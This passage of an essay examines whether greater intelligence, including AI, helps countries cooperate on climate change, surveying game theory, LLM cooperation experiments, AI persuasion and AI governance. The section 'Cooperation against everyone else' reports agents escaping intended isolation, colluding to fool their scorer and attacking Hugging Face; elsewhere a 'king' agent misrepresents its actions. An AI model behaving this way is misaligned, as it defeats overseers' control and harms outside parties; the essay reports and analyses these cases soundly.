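Abundance lowers the value only of things that become abundant. More energy wouldn't create a second Jerusalem or let two rivals rule the same country. Europe was richer than it had ever been when it went to war in 1914, and Russia was already the largest country in the world when it invaded Ukraine.

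Some countries would also get the new wealth before others and could grow stronger very quickly, which is how the commitment problem begins. Oil exporters would lose much of their income and power, and with good forecasts they would know this in advance. An exporter that expects cheap energy to ruin it within ten years has the same reason to fight now as country B had when its chance of winning was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

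## Whether more capable agents cooperate better

After the Copenhagen summit failed, James Lovelock said that we weren't yet clever enough to deal with climate change. If he was right, cleverer agents should cooperate better, and a superintelligence should cooperate best. Game theory can test much of this without an experiment, because it usually works out how perfectly rational players would fare.

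### Playing the same game every year

The 100 countries ended with nothing in a game they played once. If they play it every year instead, each country can keep cutting its emissions as long as all the others do. If one country stops, everybody stops for good. A country that keeps cutting gains 90.5 units a year. One that cheats gains 99 in the first year and nothing afterwards, so by the end of the second year it has gained less than if it had kept cutting. Countries that expect to go on dealing with each other can cooperate without anyone to force them.

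They can also go on not cooperating. If no country has ever cut its emissions and none would respond to another's cuts, a country that starts cutting loses 8.5 units every year. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of both results. If a game is likely enough to continue, repetition can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to the original one. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so even perfectly rational players who start there can stay there, because none of them gains by changing course alone.

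The threat of punishment is also hard to believe because the other 99 countries would do better to carry on without the cheat, just as they would if a country refused to join a treaty. Foresight makes cooperation harder here, since a country that didn't foresee this would keep cutting emissions for fear of punishment.

### Why some good bargains fail

Hidden information limits what even perfect bargainers can achieve. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know what an item is worth to themselves but not what it is worth to the other. Ideally they would trade whenever the buyer values it more. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee this if either side can walk away, no outsider puts in money, and the ranges of their possible values overlap.

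The proof covers haggling, sealed bids, mediators and every other bargaining procedure, including ones not yet invented. For any procedure, we can imagine a broker who asks both sides for their true values and then acts for each as they would have acted themselves. Anyone who could gain by lying to this broker could also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore needed to check only procedures in which neither side can gain by lying.

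A seller who would accept 0.2 can claim to need 0.4, so he will tell the truth only if he does at least as well as he would by lying. The buyer can likewise understate what he would pay. When their values are close together, the gain from the trade is too small to give both of them enough reason to be honest.

In the standard example, each value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The best possible procedure is for both sides to name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, to trade at the midpoint of the two prices. The seller's best strategy is to ask for two thirds of his value plus 1/4, and the buyer's is to offer two thirds of his value plus 1/12.

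| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Seller asks | Buyer offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.35 | Trade at 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Trade at 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.48 | No trade |

In the last row, both would have gained from a price of 0.5, but each held out for a little more. With these strategies, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. If they made every worthwhile trade, their combined gain would average 1/6. The best procedure gives them 9/64, or about 84 percent of that. They miss seven of every sixteen worthwhile trades, but only the ones with the smallest gains.

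An outsider could get them to make every worthwhile trade by paying them to take part, but the payment would have to be at least 1/6, which equals the expected gain from trading.

Greater intelligence wouldn't help the buyer and seller, because the theorem already assumes that both play perfectly. A superintelligent mediator couldn't beat 84 percent either if it knew only what the two sides told it. Still, 84 percent is much better than the tenth of the possible gain that the ten-member climate treaty captured. Larger groups do worse. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990) that when everyone has to consent to a shared project and can hide what it is worth to them, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows.

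The theorem holds only under certain assumptions. One of these, according to lecture notes from Ohio State University, is that neither side can prove to the other how much it values what they are bargaining over. Forethought's AI auditor might make such proof possible if both sides gave it access.

The other is that one side owns everything at the start. If each owns half, they can agree that whoever reports the higher value will buy the other's half for a third of that value. Someone who exaggerates may overpay, and someone who understates may sell for too little. Since neither knows whether he will be buying or selling, each does best to report his true value, and the person who values the thing more always gets it. In this example, changing who owns what guarantees that outcome, which making the two sides cleverer could not do.

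### Agents that can read each other's code

Computer programs have a way to cooperate that people don't, because they can read each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a prisoner's dilemma in which two programs can do this before they choose. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses a version in which each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

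One of Tennenholtz's programs cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. The programs cooperate even though they play only once and no authority enforces anything.

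This program is fragile, because a single extra space in the other's code makes it defect. It could simulate the other program instead, but if each simulates the other, neither may ever finish. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) solves this with programs that search for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. These programs can cooperate without having identical code, and they never cooperate with a program that defects.

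Two such programs would find a proof that they both cooperate, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of it, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists.

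Letting agents read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection is still a program equilibrium. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for such games, and some of the programs were cooperative while others were deceptive.

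States can't use this method yet, because a government doesn't run on code that others can read. It makes decisions through cabinet meetings, elections and secret advice, and the next government can reverse them. If a country handed control of its climate policy or missiles to a program, its rivals would need to know that the program they had read was the one in charge. The country might also have to reveal secrets, as Japan would have had to in 1904. The closest equivalent governments have is a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have ratified it. Each country promises to cooperate if the others do, in a text they can all read.

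### Experiments with people

The best evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate comes from *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), by Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos. They gave people a test of abstract reasoning and separated the higher scorers from the lower. The members of each group then played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one another. Two players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another.

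Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Over time, cooperation became almost universal among the higher scorers and declined among the lower scorers. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gains 2 points immediately. But if the partner then stops cooperating, the player earns 23 fewer points in each later round, and there are three more rounds on average. The higher scorers were better at resisting the immediate gain.

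When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50 percent, the higher scorers also defected more and more. Their intelligence had helped them see where their interests lay, rather than making them nicer. This is encouraging for long relationships between two parties who can punish each other. But climate change involves nearly 200 countries, and a government that pays to cut emissions may be out of office before anyone benefits.

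Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of a different kind of knowledge in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Students in groups of ten could each contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. Every chip in the pool returned 5 cents to each player, but half of a player's chips cost €1 each to contribute. If the group fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew it was 150 chips, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only that it was between 100 and 200.

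A player's incentives explain why. If the threshold is 150 and the player's fair share would bring the group just up to it, holding back costs the player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player, and the chip returns another 5 cents, so the player spends €1 to gain 20 cents.

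Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be affected cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold. Better climate science would therefore help most by locating the threshold rather than refining estimates of the damage. In later experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation recovered only once the range of possible thresholds was quite narrow, so narrowing it modestly might achieve nothing. A superintelligence might be able to narrow it a lot, if the climate has a sharp threshold.

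### What happened when language models began to reason

Researchers can vary reasoning much more directly in language models than in people. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), models played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player either keeps its points or puts them in a pool, which is doubled and split equally. A player gets back only half of what it puts in, so it does better by keeping its points, although all four would double their points if they all contributed.

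Li and Shirado found that OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered immediately, but in 33 percent when they made it work through 15 steps first. They also compared ordinary models with related ones designed to reason before answering.

| Developer | Contributed, ordinary model | Contributed, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 100% | 2% |
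| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99% | 93% |

Contributing is a mistake for a selfish player in a single game, so the reasoning models' choices made sense there. But they did no better when the game continued for ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners but lowered the whole group's earnings. Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not how many rounds there would be, so o1 had less reason to think ahead than the people in Proto's experiment.

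In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. The copies could also join an institution whose members rewarded and punished one another. Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens per round, close to the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

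The results for OpenAI's o3-mini complicate the paper's title. The model contributed more the more it reasoned, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting to 12.6 at the highest. But its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0, less than the 40 that everyone gets if nobody contributes. Its punishments also rose from 0.22 to 0.88 for every reward, and with each punishment the punisher loses one token and the punished player loses three.

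### Newer models follow the incentives

These models are now old, and later results cast doubt on the simple claim that reasoning makes AI selfish. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. With no arrangement to support cooperation, all the modern models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned. Only the old GPT-4o often cooperated.

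Then they added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. They also simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned the most.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain | Share after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation (new partners who can see one's record) | 23–32% | Not tested |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that acts for those who agree to it | 70% | 100% |
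| Binding contracts with payments | 80% | 100% |

Without an arrangement such as contracts or repeated play, switching to the highest-earning models eliminated what little cooperation there was, but with one, the same switch made cooperation nearly universal. The same selfish models can produce either result, so the arrangement matters more than their motives. Contracts worked best, but they are also the hardest arrangement for countries to copy, because nobody can enforce a contract against a country. Repeated play doesn't need an enforcer, but it was tested only in dilemmas with two or three players.

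*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) supports this reading. In a game where cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 always cooperated when they could reason, while models that didn't reason sometimes failed to.

Training also matters a lot. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games. The models differed little in how well they competed and coordinated, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. A model's developer explained more of the variation among models than its size or reasoning ability. Over successive generations, cooperation fell in OpenAI's small models and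 rose in Google's.

Agents with high cooperation rates can behave very differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through the ninth of ten rounds, but never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round.

Some models cooperate even when it leaves them worse off on average. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game much like Barrett and Dannenberg's. Six players start with 40 units each and must together put 120 into a pool over ten rounds. If they fall short, they risk losing everything they have left. An equal share is 20 units, half of what each player starts with, so reaching the target is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 50 percent.

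Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, which only wasted units. Several could correctly identify which choice had the higher payoff, but hardly changed what they did. Groups of such models look very cooperative, but they might also cooperate when doing so is a mistake.

Greater ability doesn't reliably help even when the players want exactly the same thing. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair win 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or she can signal to him by switching a light on or off, without losing points. Since they haven't agreed on what the light means, she should give up the 5 points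 and let him see the animal.

Gemini 3 Pro treated a light as the signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the signal for a dog, and each treated its own choice as the natural one. The small model Qwen3-14B accepted a penalty to take the safe option, while a much larger model from the same family kept switching the light on. More reasoning helped some newer models, including Claude Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Giving the players the same short set of general principles for coordinating mostly solved the problem.

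Ability has helped more when models share a resource and can talk. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested models in *GovSim*, a simulation of common resources such as a fishery. All but the most capable models used up the resource, and even the best preserved it in fewer than 54 percent of runs. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a group of GPT-5 agents with equal power preserved a similar resource in all five runs. When one agent had the power of a king and could misrepresent what it was doing, the resource never lasted the full twelve rounds, even though the agents were just as capable. The king took an average of 59 percent of what was left each round.

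All these experiments deserve some caution. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 open models and found that reversing the order of two options lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. The models' training data also includes descriptions of many of these games. The results are enough to reject the idea that smarter models automatically cooperate more, but we can't use them to predict how a superintelligence would behave.

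### Cooperation against everyone else

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, set up a message board, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices with help from another research group.

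Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they worked together to fool the software that scored them. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to learn something useful to the "collective". About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find out how the scoring worked. METR had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts, so some details may be wrong.

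The agents had advantages governments lack. They shared a goal, could talk freely, and had no voters or coal companies to satisfy. They also succeeded at something nobody else wanted. A group can cooperate well at the expense of everyone outside it, as companies do when they fix prices. If AI systems negotiated for governments, they might reach agreements easily because they put each other's goals, or their own, ahead of the interests of the people they represented.

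Governments would try to prevent that by choosing AI systems that served them loyally, which brings back the original problem. In the 100-country example, a government whose AI adviser recommends cutting emissions can gain 8.5 units by switching to one that serves only that country's interests. Every other government has the same reason to switch.

Huynh and colleagues simulated how such a choice could play out, using players who copy those that earn more. Within any one group, whoever contributes less ends up with more, whether or not the group succeeds. When the whole population was a single group of six, copying favoured the model that contributed least, and more groups failed. In a larger population that kept mixing, a model that gave exactly its fair share did best when the risk was moderate or high, because models that contributed less were often in groups that failed. Countries can't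 mix this way because they all share one atmosphere.

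## Whether AI can change political will

A loyal AI adviser will recommend cooperation only when it suits the government it serves. AI might achieve more by changing what voters and leaders want. Friedman says willpower is what we lack, so if AI could produce it, his case against waiting for superintelligence would be much weaker. Nearly all the research on this is about climate change and ordinary policy disputes, so we can learn little from it about leaders who are considering war.

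### What people say they want

In 2021 and 2022 the economist Peter Andre and three colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. According to Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024), 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming, and 89 percent wanted more political action. But on average, respondents guessed that only 43 percent of people in their own country would give the money.

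Evans (2024) interviewed the researchers for *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*. They said that most people in 114 of the countries were willing to pay, but that in 110 of those countries most people thought they were in the minority.

Attendees of the 2024 United Nations Environment Assembly also underestimated how many people are willing to contribute to climate action. *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute* (Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti, 2025) reports that 191 attendees estimated the worldwide share at 37 percent on average. At least 24 of them were active negotiators, according to the Environmental Change Institute's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action*.

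Telling a pollster that you would pay is easy, and Andre and his co-authors warn against treating their figures as support for any particular policy. The share of people willing to pay was also lower in some of the richest countries, at 48 percent in Britain and the United States compared with 83 percent in Bangladesh.

### Whether it helps to correct the mistake

Suppose 69 of 100 voters would campaign for a carbon tax if they expected at least half of the others to support it. Each of them believes that only 43 would, so nobody campaigns, which seems to confirm their belief. If a source they trusted gave them the true figure, all 69 would start campaigning. They fail to act together only because they don't know what the others would do, and AI could easily tell them.

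In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues describe three ways in which learning the true figure might change what people do. They may feel freer to say what they already think. They may decide that acting is worth the trouble because others will act too. Or they may take the majority's opinion as evidence that it is right.

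Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) describe an encouraging American trial in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*. They asked 6,000 people to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and carried out the choices of a few participants picked at random. People who learned that 79 percent of Americans think the public should try to fight global warming gave $16 (6.3 percent) more than the control group. The information also raised support for climate policies, and had the largest effect on people who doubted that climate change was real or dangerous.

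Trials in other countries found much smaller effects. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, told people in 11 countries how many of their compatriots believe in human-caused climate change. At most, this made believers slightly more willing to voice their opinion. Barnfield and colleagues showed Germans a page of real poll results before the 2021 election. Two weeks later, they still gave higher estimates of public support, but their own views and plans had hardly changed. They were at first slightly more likely to think climate policies could pass, but the University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change* reports that this effect had faded by the second survey.

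Kevin Tiede and colleagues also checked whether people did what they said they would. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, reports that 37 percent of participants in one of their surveys said they would give 1 percent of their household income to the charity WWF, but 4 percent did when given the chance. Participants had overestimated this share, guessing 23 percent. In later surveys, learning that 68 percent of others were willing to donate made people more willing themselves, but had no obvious effect on donations.

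In the example of the 100 voters, correcting the voters' low expectations of each other works only if the 69 who say they would campaign mean it. If only four of them would, the others were right to expect little.

But each of the 100 countries would lose by cutting emissions alone and gain if all of them cut. Similarly, someone who won't give 1 percent of their income to a charity might still vote for a 1 percent tax on everybody. Donations are therefore a poor measure of people's willingness to act if everyone else does too, and the American trial did find more support for policies.

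AI can help find where people most misjudge each other's support for climate action. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) asked four language models to predict how people in 125 countries would estimate that support among their compatriots. The best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by about 5 points, but an ordinary statistical regression did equally well. Better predictions won't help much if correcting people's misjudgments has so little effect.

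Correcting politicians' mistakes about public opinion may be even harder. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) offered American legislators accurate data on their constituents' opinions in two trials. Only 11 percent looked at the data in the first trial and 2.3 percent in the second, according to PoliSciData, and those who looked were no more accurate afterwards. A superintelligent AI that measured public opinion would have the same trouble getting legislators to look at its data.

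Explaining what a policy would do seems more promising. In an OECD survey of 40,000 people in 20 countries, described by Our World in Data, a video about how particular climate policies work raised support for them more than a video about the damage from climate change, and showing both raised it most. People mainly wanted to know whether a policy would cut emissions, whether it would hurt the poor and whether they themselves would lose from it. Unlike a video, an AI system could answer the last question for each household.

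### A machine that looks for common ground

People who all want action may still disagree about what to do. Google DeepMind built an AI mediator for such disagreements and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how discussion can lead to mutual understanding. Its developers tested it with 5,734 people in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

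1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The machine holds a simulated election with those rankings and shows the group the most successful drafts.
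5. The members rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The machine writes new drafts in response, and the group votes again.

The simulated election favours compromise because it compares the drafts two at a time. Suppose these are the predicted rankings for a group of five:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lower the age to 16 | Try it in local elections | Keep it at 18 |
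| 2 | Keep it at 18 | Try it in local elections | Lower the age to 16 |
| 1 | Try it in local elections | Lower the age to 16 | Keep it at 18 |

Only one member's first choice is to try it in local elections. But three of the five prefer that to lowering the age everywhere, and three prefer it to keeping the age at 18, so it wins.

In the tests, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time and found them clearer and less biased. The groups also ended less divided than they began. The machine's statements gave minority views their fair weight at first, and more than that after the round of criticism. The developers got similar results with a 200-person online assembly representative of the British population.

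Fifty-six percent is a fairly narrow win. The machine's bigger advantage is that it takes seconds and could in principle handle far more people. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then repeating the process with groups of tables. They warn that a statement acceptable to so many people might have very little substance, and that nobody could easily check whether it reflected all 1,000 opinions.

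The model that predicted people's rankings was small and old, but it predicted them better than a much larger general-purpose model. Its advantage came from training on people's actual choices, not from greater general intelligence.

People's time may now be the main limit, since they still have to read, write and return for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. That would save time, but people who don't take part have no opportunity to change their minds, and changing minds was one of the original machine's more useful effects.

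Governments have mostly used AI to sort opinions, which is simpler than mediating between people. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the British government used AI this way on responses from more than 100,000 people before its 2023 summit on AI safety. The declaration governments signed there contained no binding commitments.

An assembly's agreement can also have little effect. In 2020 a French assembly of 150 citizens, chosen by lot, made 149 proposals for cutting emissions. President Macron had promised to pass them on without filtering, but he rejected three, including a levy on company dividends, and the government and parliament weakened many others. The citizens had reached agreement without AI, but they had no power over the people who would lose from their proposals, so the distributive conflict remained.

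### How well AI persuades

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average change in rating, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

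| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

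The AI won largely by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Extra speed and volume may matter more here than extra intelligence, although a superintelligence might think of arguments none of these models could.

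AI also persuaded people to donate more in another experiment, in which they could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years.

These effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. When people got another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

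People's votes are also harder to change than their views on a policy they seldom consider. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment in which a six-minute conversation moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100, which is still more than a typical campaign advertisement achieves.

### From opinion to law

A law needs a majority only on the day it passes, so persuasion that fades within months could still have a lasting effect if politicians used the brief rise in support to pass a law that creates its own supporters. Germany's guaranteed price for solar power, for example, gave the owners of panels a reason to defend the policy after everyone else had stopped thinking about it. Australia's short-lived carbon price created fewer committed defenders.

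Organised opponents can stop a popular law from passing. In 2018, voters in Washington State rejected a fee on carbon emissions by 57 percent to 43, although it had led in an October poll. Oil companies paid for most of a $31 million campaign against it. The campaign may not have been the only reason for the defeat, since support for a new tax often falls as the vote approaches.

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes in American policy between 1981 and 2002. They found that the average citizen's opinion had almost no effect on which changes the government adopted, after accounting for what rich people and interest groups wanted. Critics replied that average and rich Americans want the same thing on most questions, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion influenced policy.

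American climate policy fits their finding fairly well. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* noted in 2022 that the country had never adopted a major national climate policy, even though solid majorities wanted strong action. Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy that August. A new majority repealed many of them in 2025, though public opinion had changed much less than control of Congress.

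AI that moves public opinion by a few points would therefore matter most where a vote is close or politicians are looking for an excuse to act, and least where a small group with a lot to lose can block a law.

### Opponents can use it too

An oil company can buy the same AI as a climate charity. If their efforts to influence policy cancel out, the policy stays the same, which suits those who profit from it.

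AI may be more useful for delaying new laws than for passing them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs but did not make them more confident, and someone who opposes a new law only needs to raise doubts about it. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are more hopeful, since 48 percent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI.

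Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. Supporters of Washington's carbon fee raised roughly half as much as its opponents. If a conversation as good as a world champion's costs a few pence, a shortage of money for canvassers would matter less. But campaigns still have to get voters to start the conversation, and a company with a large advertising budget can do that more easily. The companies that build the models could also favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

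### Whether manufactured will counts

Suppose an AI system won a referendum on a carbon tax by telling each voter whatever was most likely to persuade them, true or not. The tax might be an excellent policy, but voters would have supported it for reasons they would reject if they checked them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims, and that false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. So we can't treat a change of mind as evidence that someone has heard a good argument.

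A milder form of the objection applies to the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely with one another. Such a system might find wording that everyone endorses because it hides their disagreement. Participants have some protection, since they can criticise a statement and vote for a different one. Someone talking privately with a persuasive chatbot has less protection unless they look for the other side's case.

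One reply is that AI doesn't have to deceive anyone about what it is doing. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which labelling messages about public policy as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Campaigners would therefore lose little by disclosing their use of AI, but labels also wouldn't protect people from dishonest campaigners.

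Another reply is that we should compare AI with the persuasion people already meet, much of which is selective or misleading. Some of the models in Hackenburg's experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. 80,000 Hours suggests building AI fact checkers, which it considers much safer than tools for persuasion. A voter could ask one to check both sides' claims, but it would help only those who thought to ask and trusted the answer.

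Both replies are weaker for a superintelligence. The effect of persuasion by today's AI can wear off within a few months, and people can use a rival model to argue back. If one system could persuade nearly anyone to do nearly anything, it could get all 100 governments to sign a climate treaty, but it could just as easily get them to sign something else. It would then have much of the power of a singleton, and the governments' consent would no longer be a check on it.

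## Whether a divided world can build superintelligence safely

In 1965 Good wrote that human survival depends on building an ultra-intelligent machine soon. He quoted that sentence in a short third-person biography he wrote in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought international competition would make us unable to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared us to lemmings. Barrat describes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* how he got a copy of the biography from Good's assistant after Good died.

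Good had already seen some danger in 1965, when he wrote that the machine would end our need to invent things only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The reason he gave in 1998 for changing his mind concerned governments more than machines.

Hassabis voiced a similar worry at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that rules for AI work only if most countries agree to them, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. "Just look at climate," he said. "There seems to be less cooperation. That doesn't bode well." The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety, which critics had already faulted for containing nothing enforceable. Two months later, in his TIME interview, Hassabis said he was counting on technology to deal with the climate because of this lack of cooperation.

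His two remarks suggest an objection to the whole argument that we need superintelligence. Countries that are too divided to limit their emissions are probably too divided to build superintelligence safely, and if they can cooperate well enough to build it safely, they may be able to limit their emissions without it.

### Whether AI is easier to agree on than the climate

The objection assumes that building superintelligence safely takes cooperation. One developer might manage it alone if it were so far ahead that it could spend years checking its work. But several companies are now close together, and any that stops to check may fall behind.

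The objection also assumes that a species that fails at one kind of cooperation will fail at the other. But the same governments that struggled with carbon dioxide phased out the CFCs that were damaging the ozone layer. Someone can therefore consistently believe that we will manage AI but not the climate. There are three main reasons to think AI might be easier.

AI has few builders. In the example of the 100 countries, only ten join a stable treaty. If the world had only ten countries, the same treaty would include all of them.

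Governments can also monitor the hardware. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre full of specialised chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and analysts already track the construction of data centres by satellite. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five. Inspectors would almost certainly notice 100,000 chips, but 400 would fit in one room. Monitoring hardware might therefore work for several years, but not indefinitely.

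The third reason is that one success might settle many later problems. A climate treaty has to hold for generations, but if a safe superintelligence could help countries keep their other agreements, they would have to cooperate really well only once. They might get only one attempt, though. Governments had time to amend the Montreal Protocol when the substitutes for CFCs turned out to warm the planet, but they might not be able to correct a superintelligence with the wrong goal. *The Problem* (2024), from MIRI, a California research institute that has long warned of this danger, argues that the expected result of building a superintelligence with anything like present methods is human extinction. It adds that sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent this.

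The incentives look worse for AI than for the climate in one respect. *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI brings ever more wealth and power until it crosses a threshold that nobody can locate. The page compares this to nuclear power plants that earn more the further they enrich their uranium, until at some unknown level they set fire to the atmosphere. Barrett and Dannenberg's students faced a similar problem, and their cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was.

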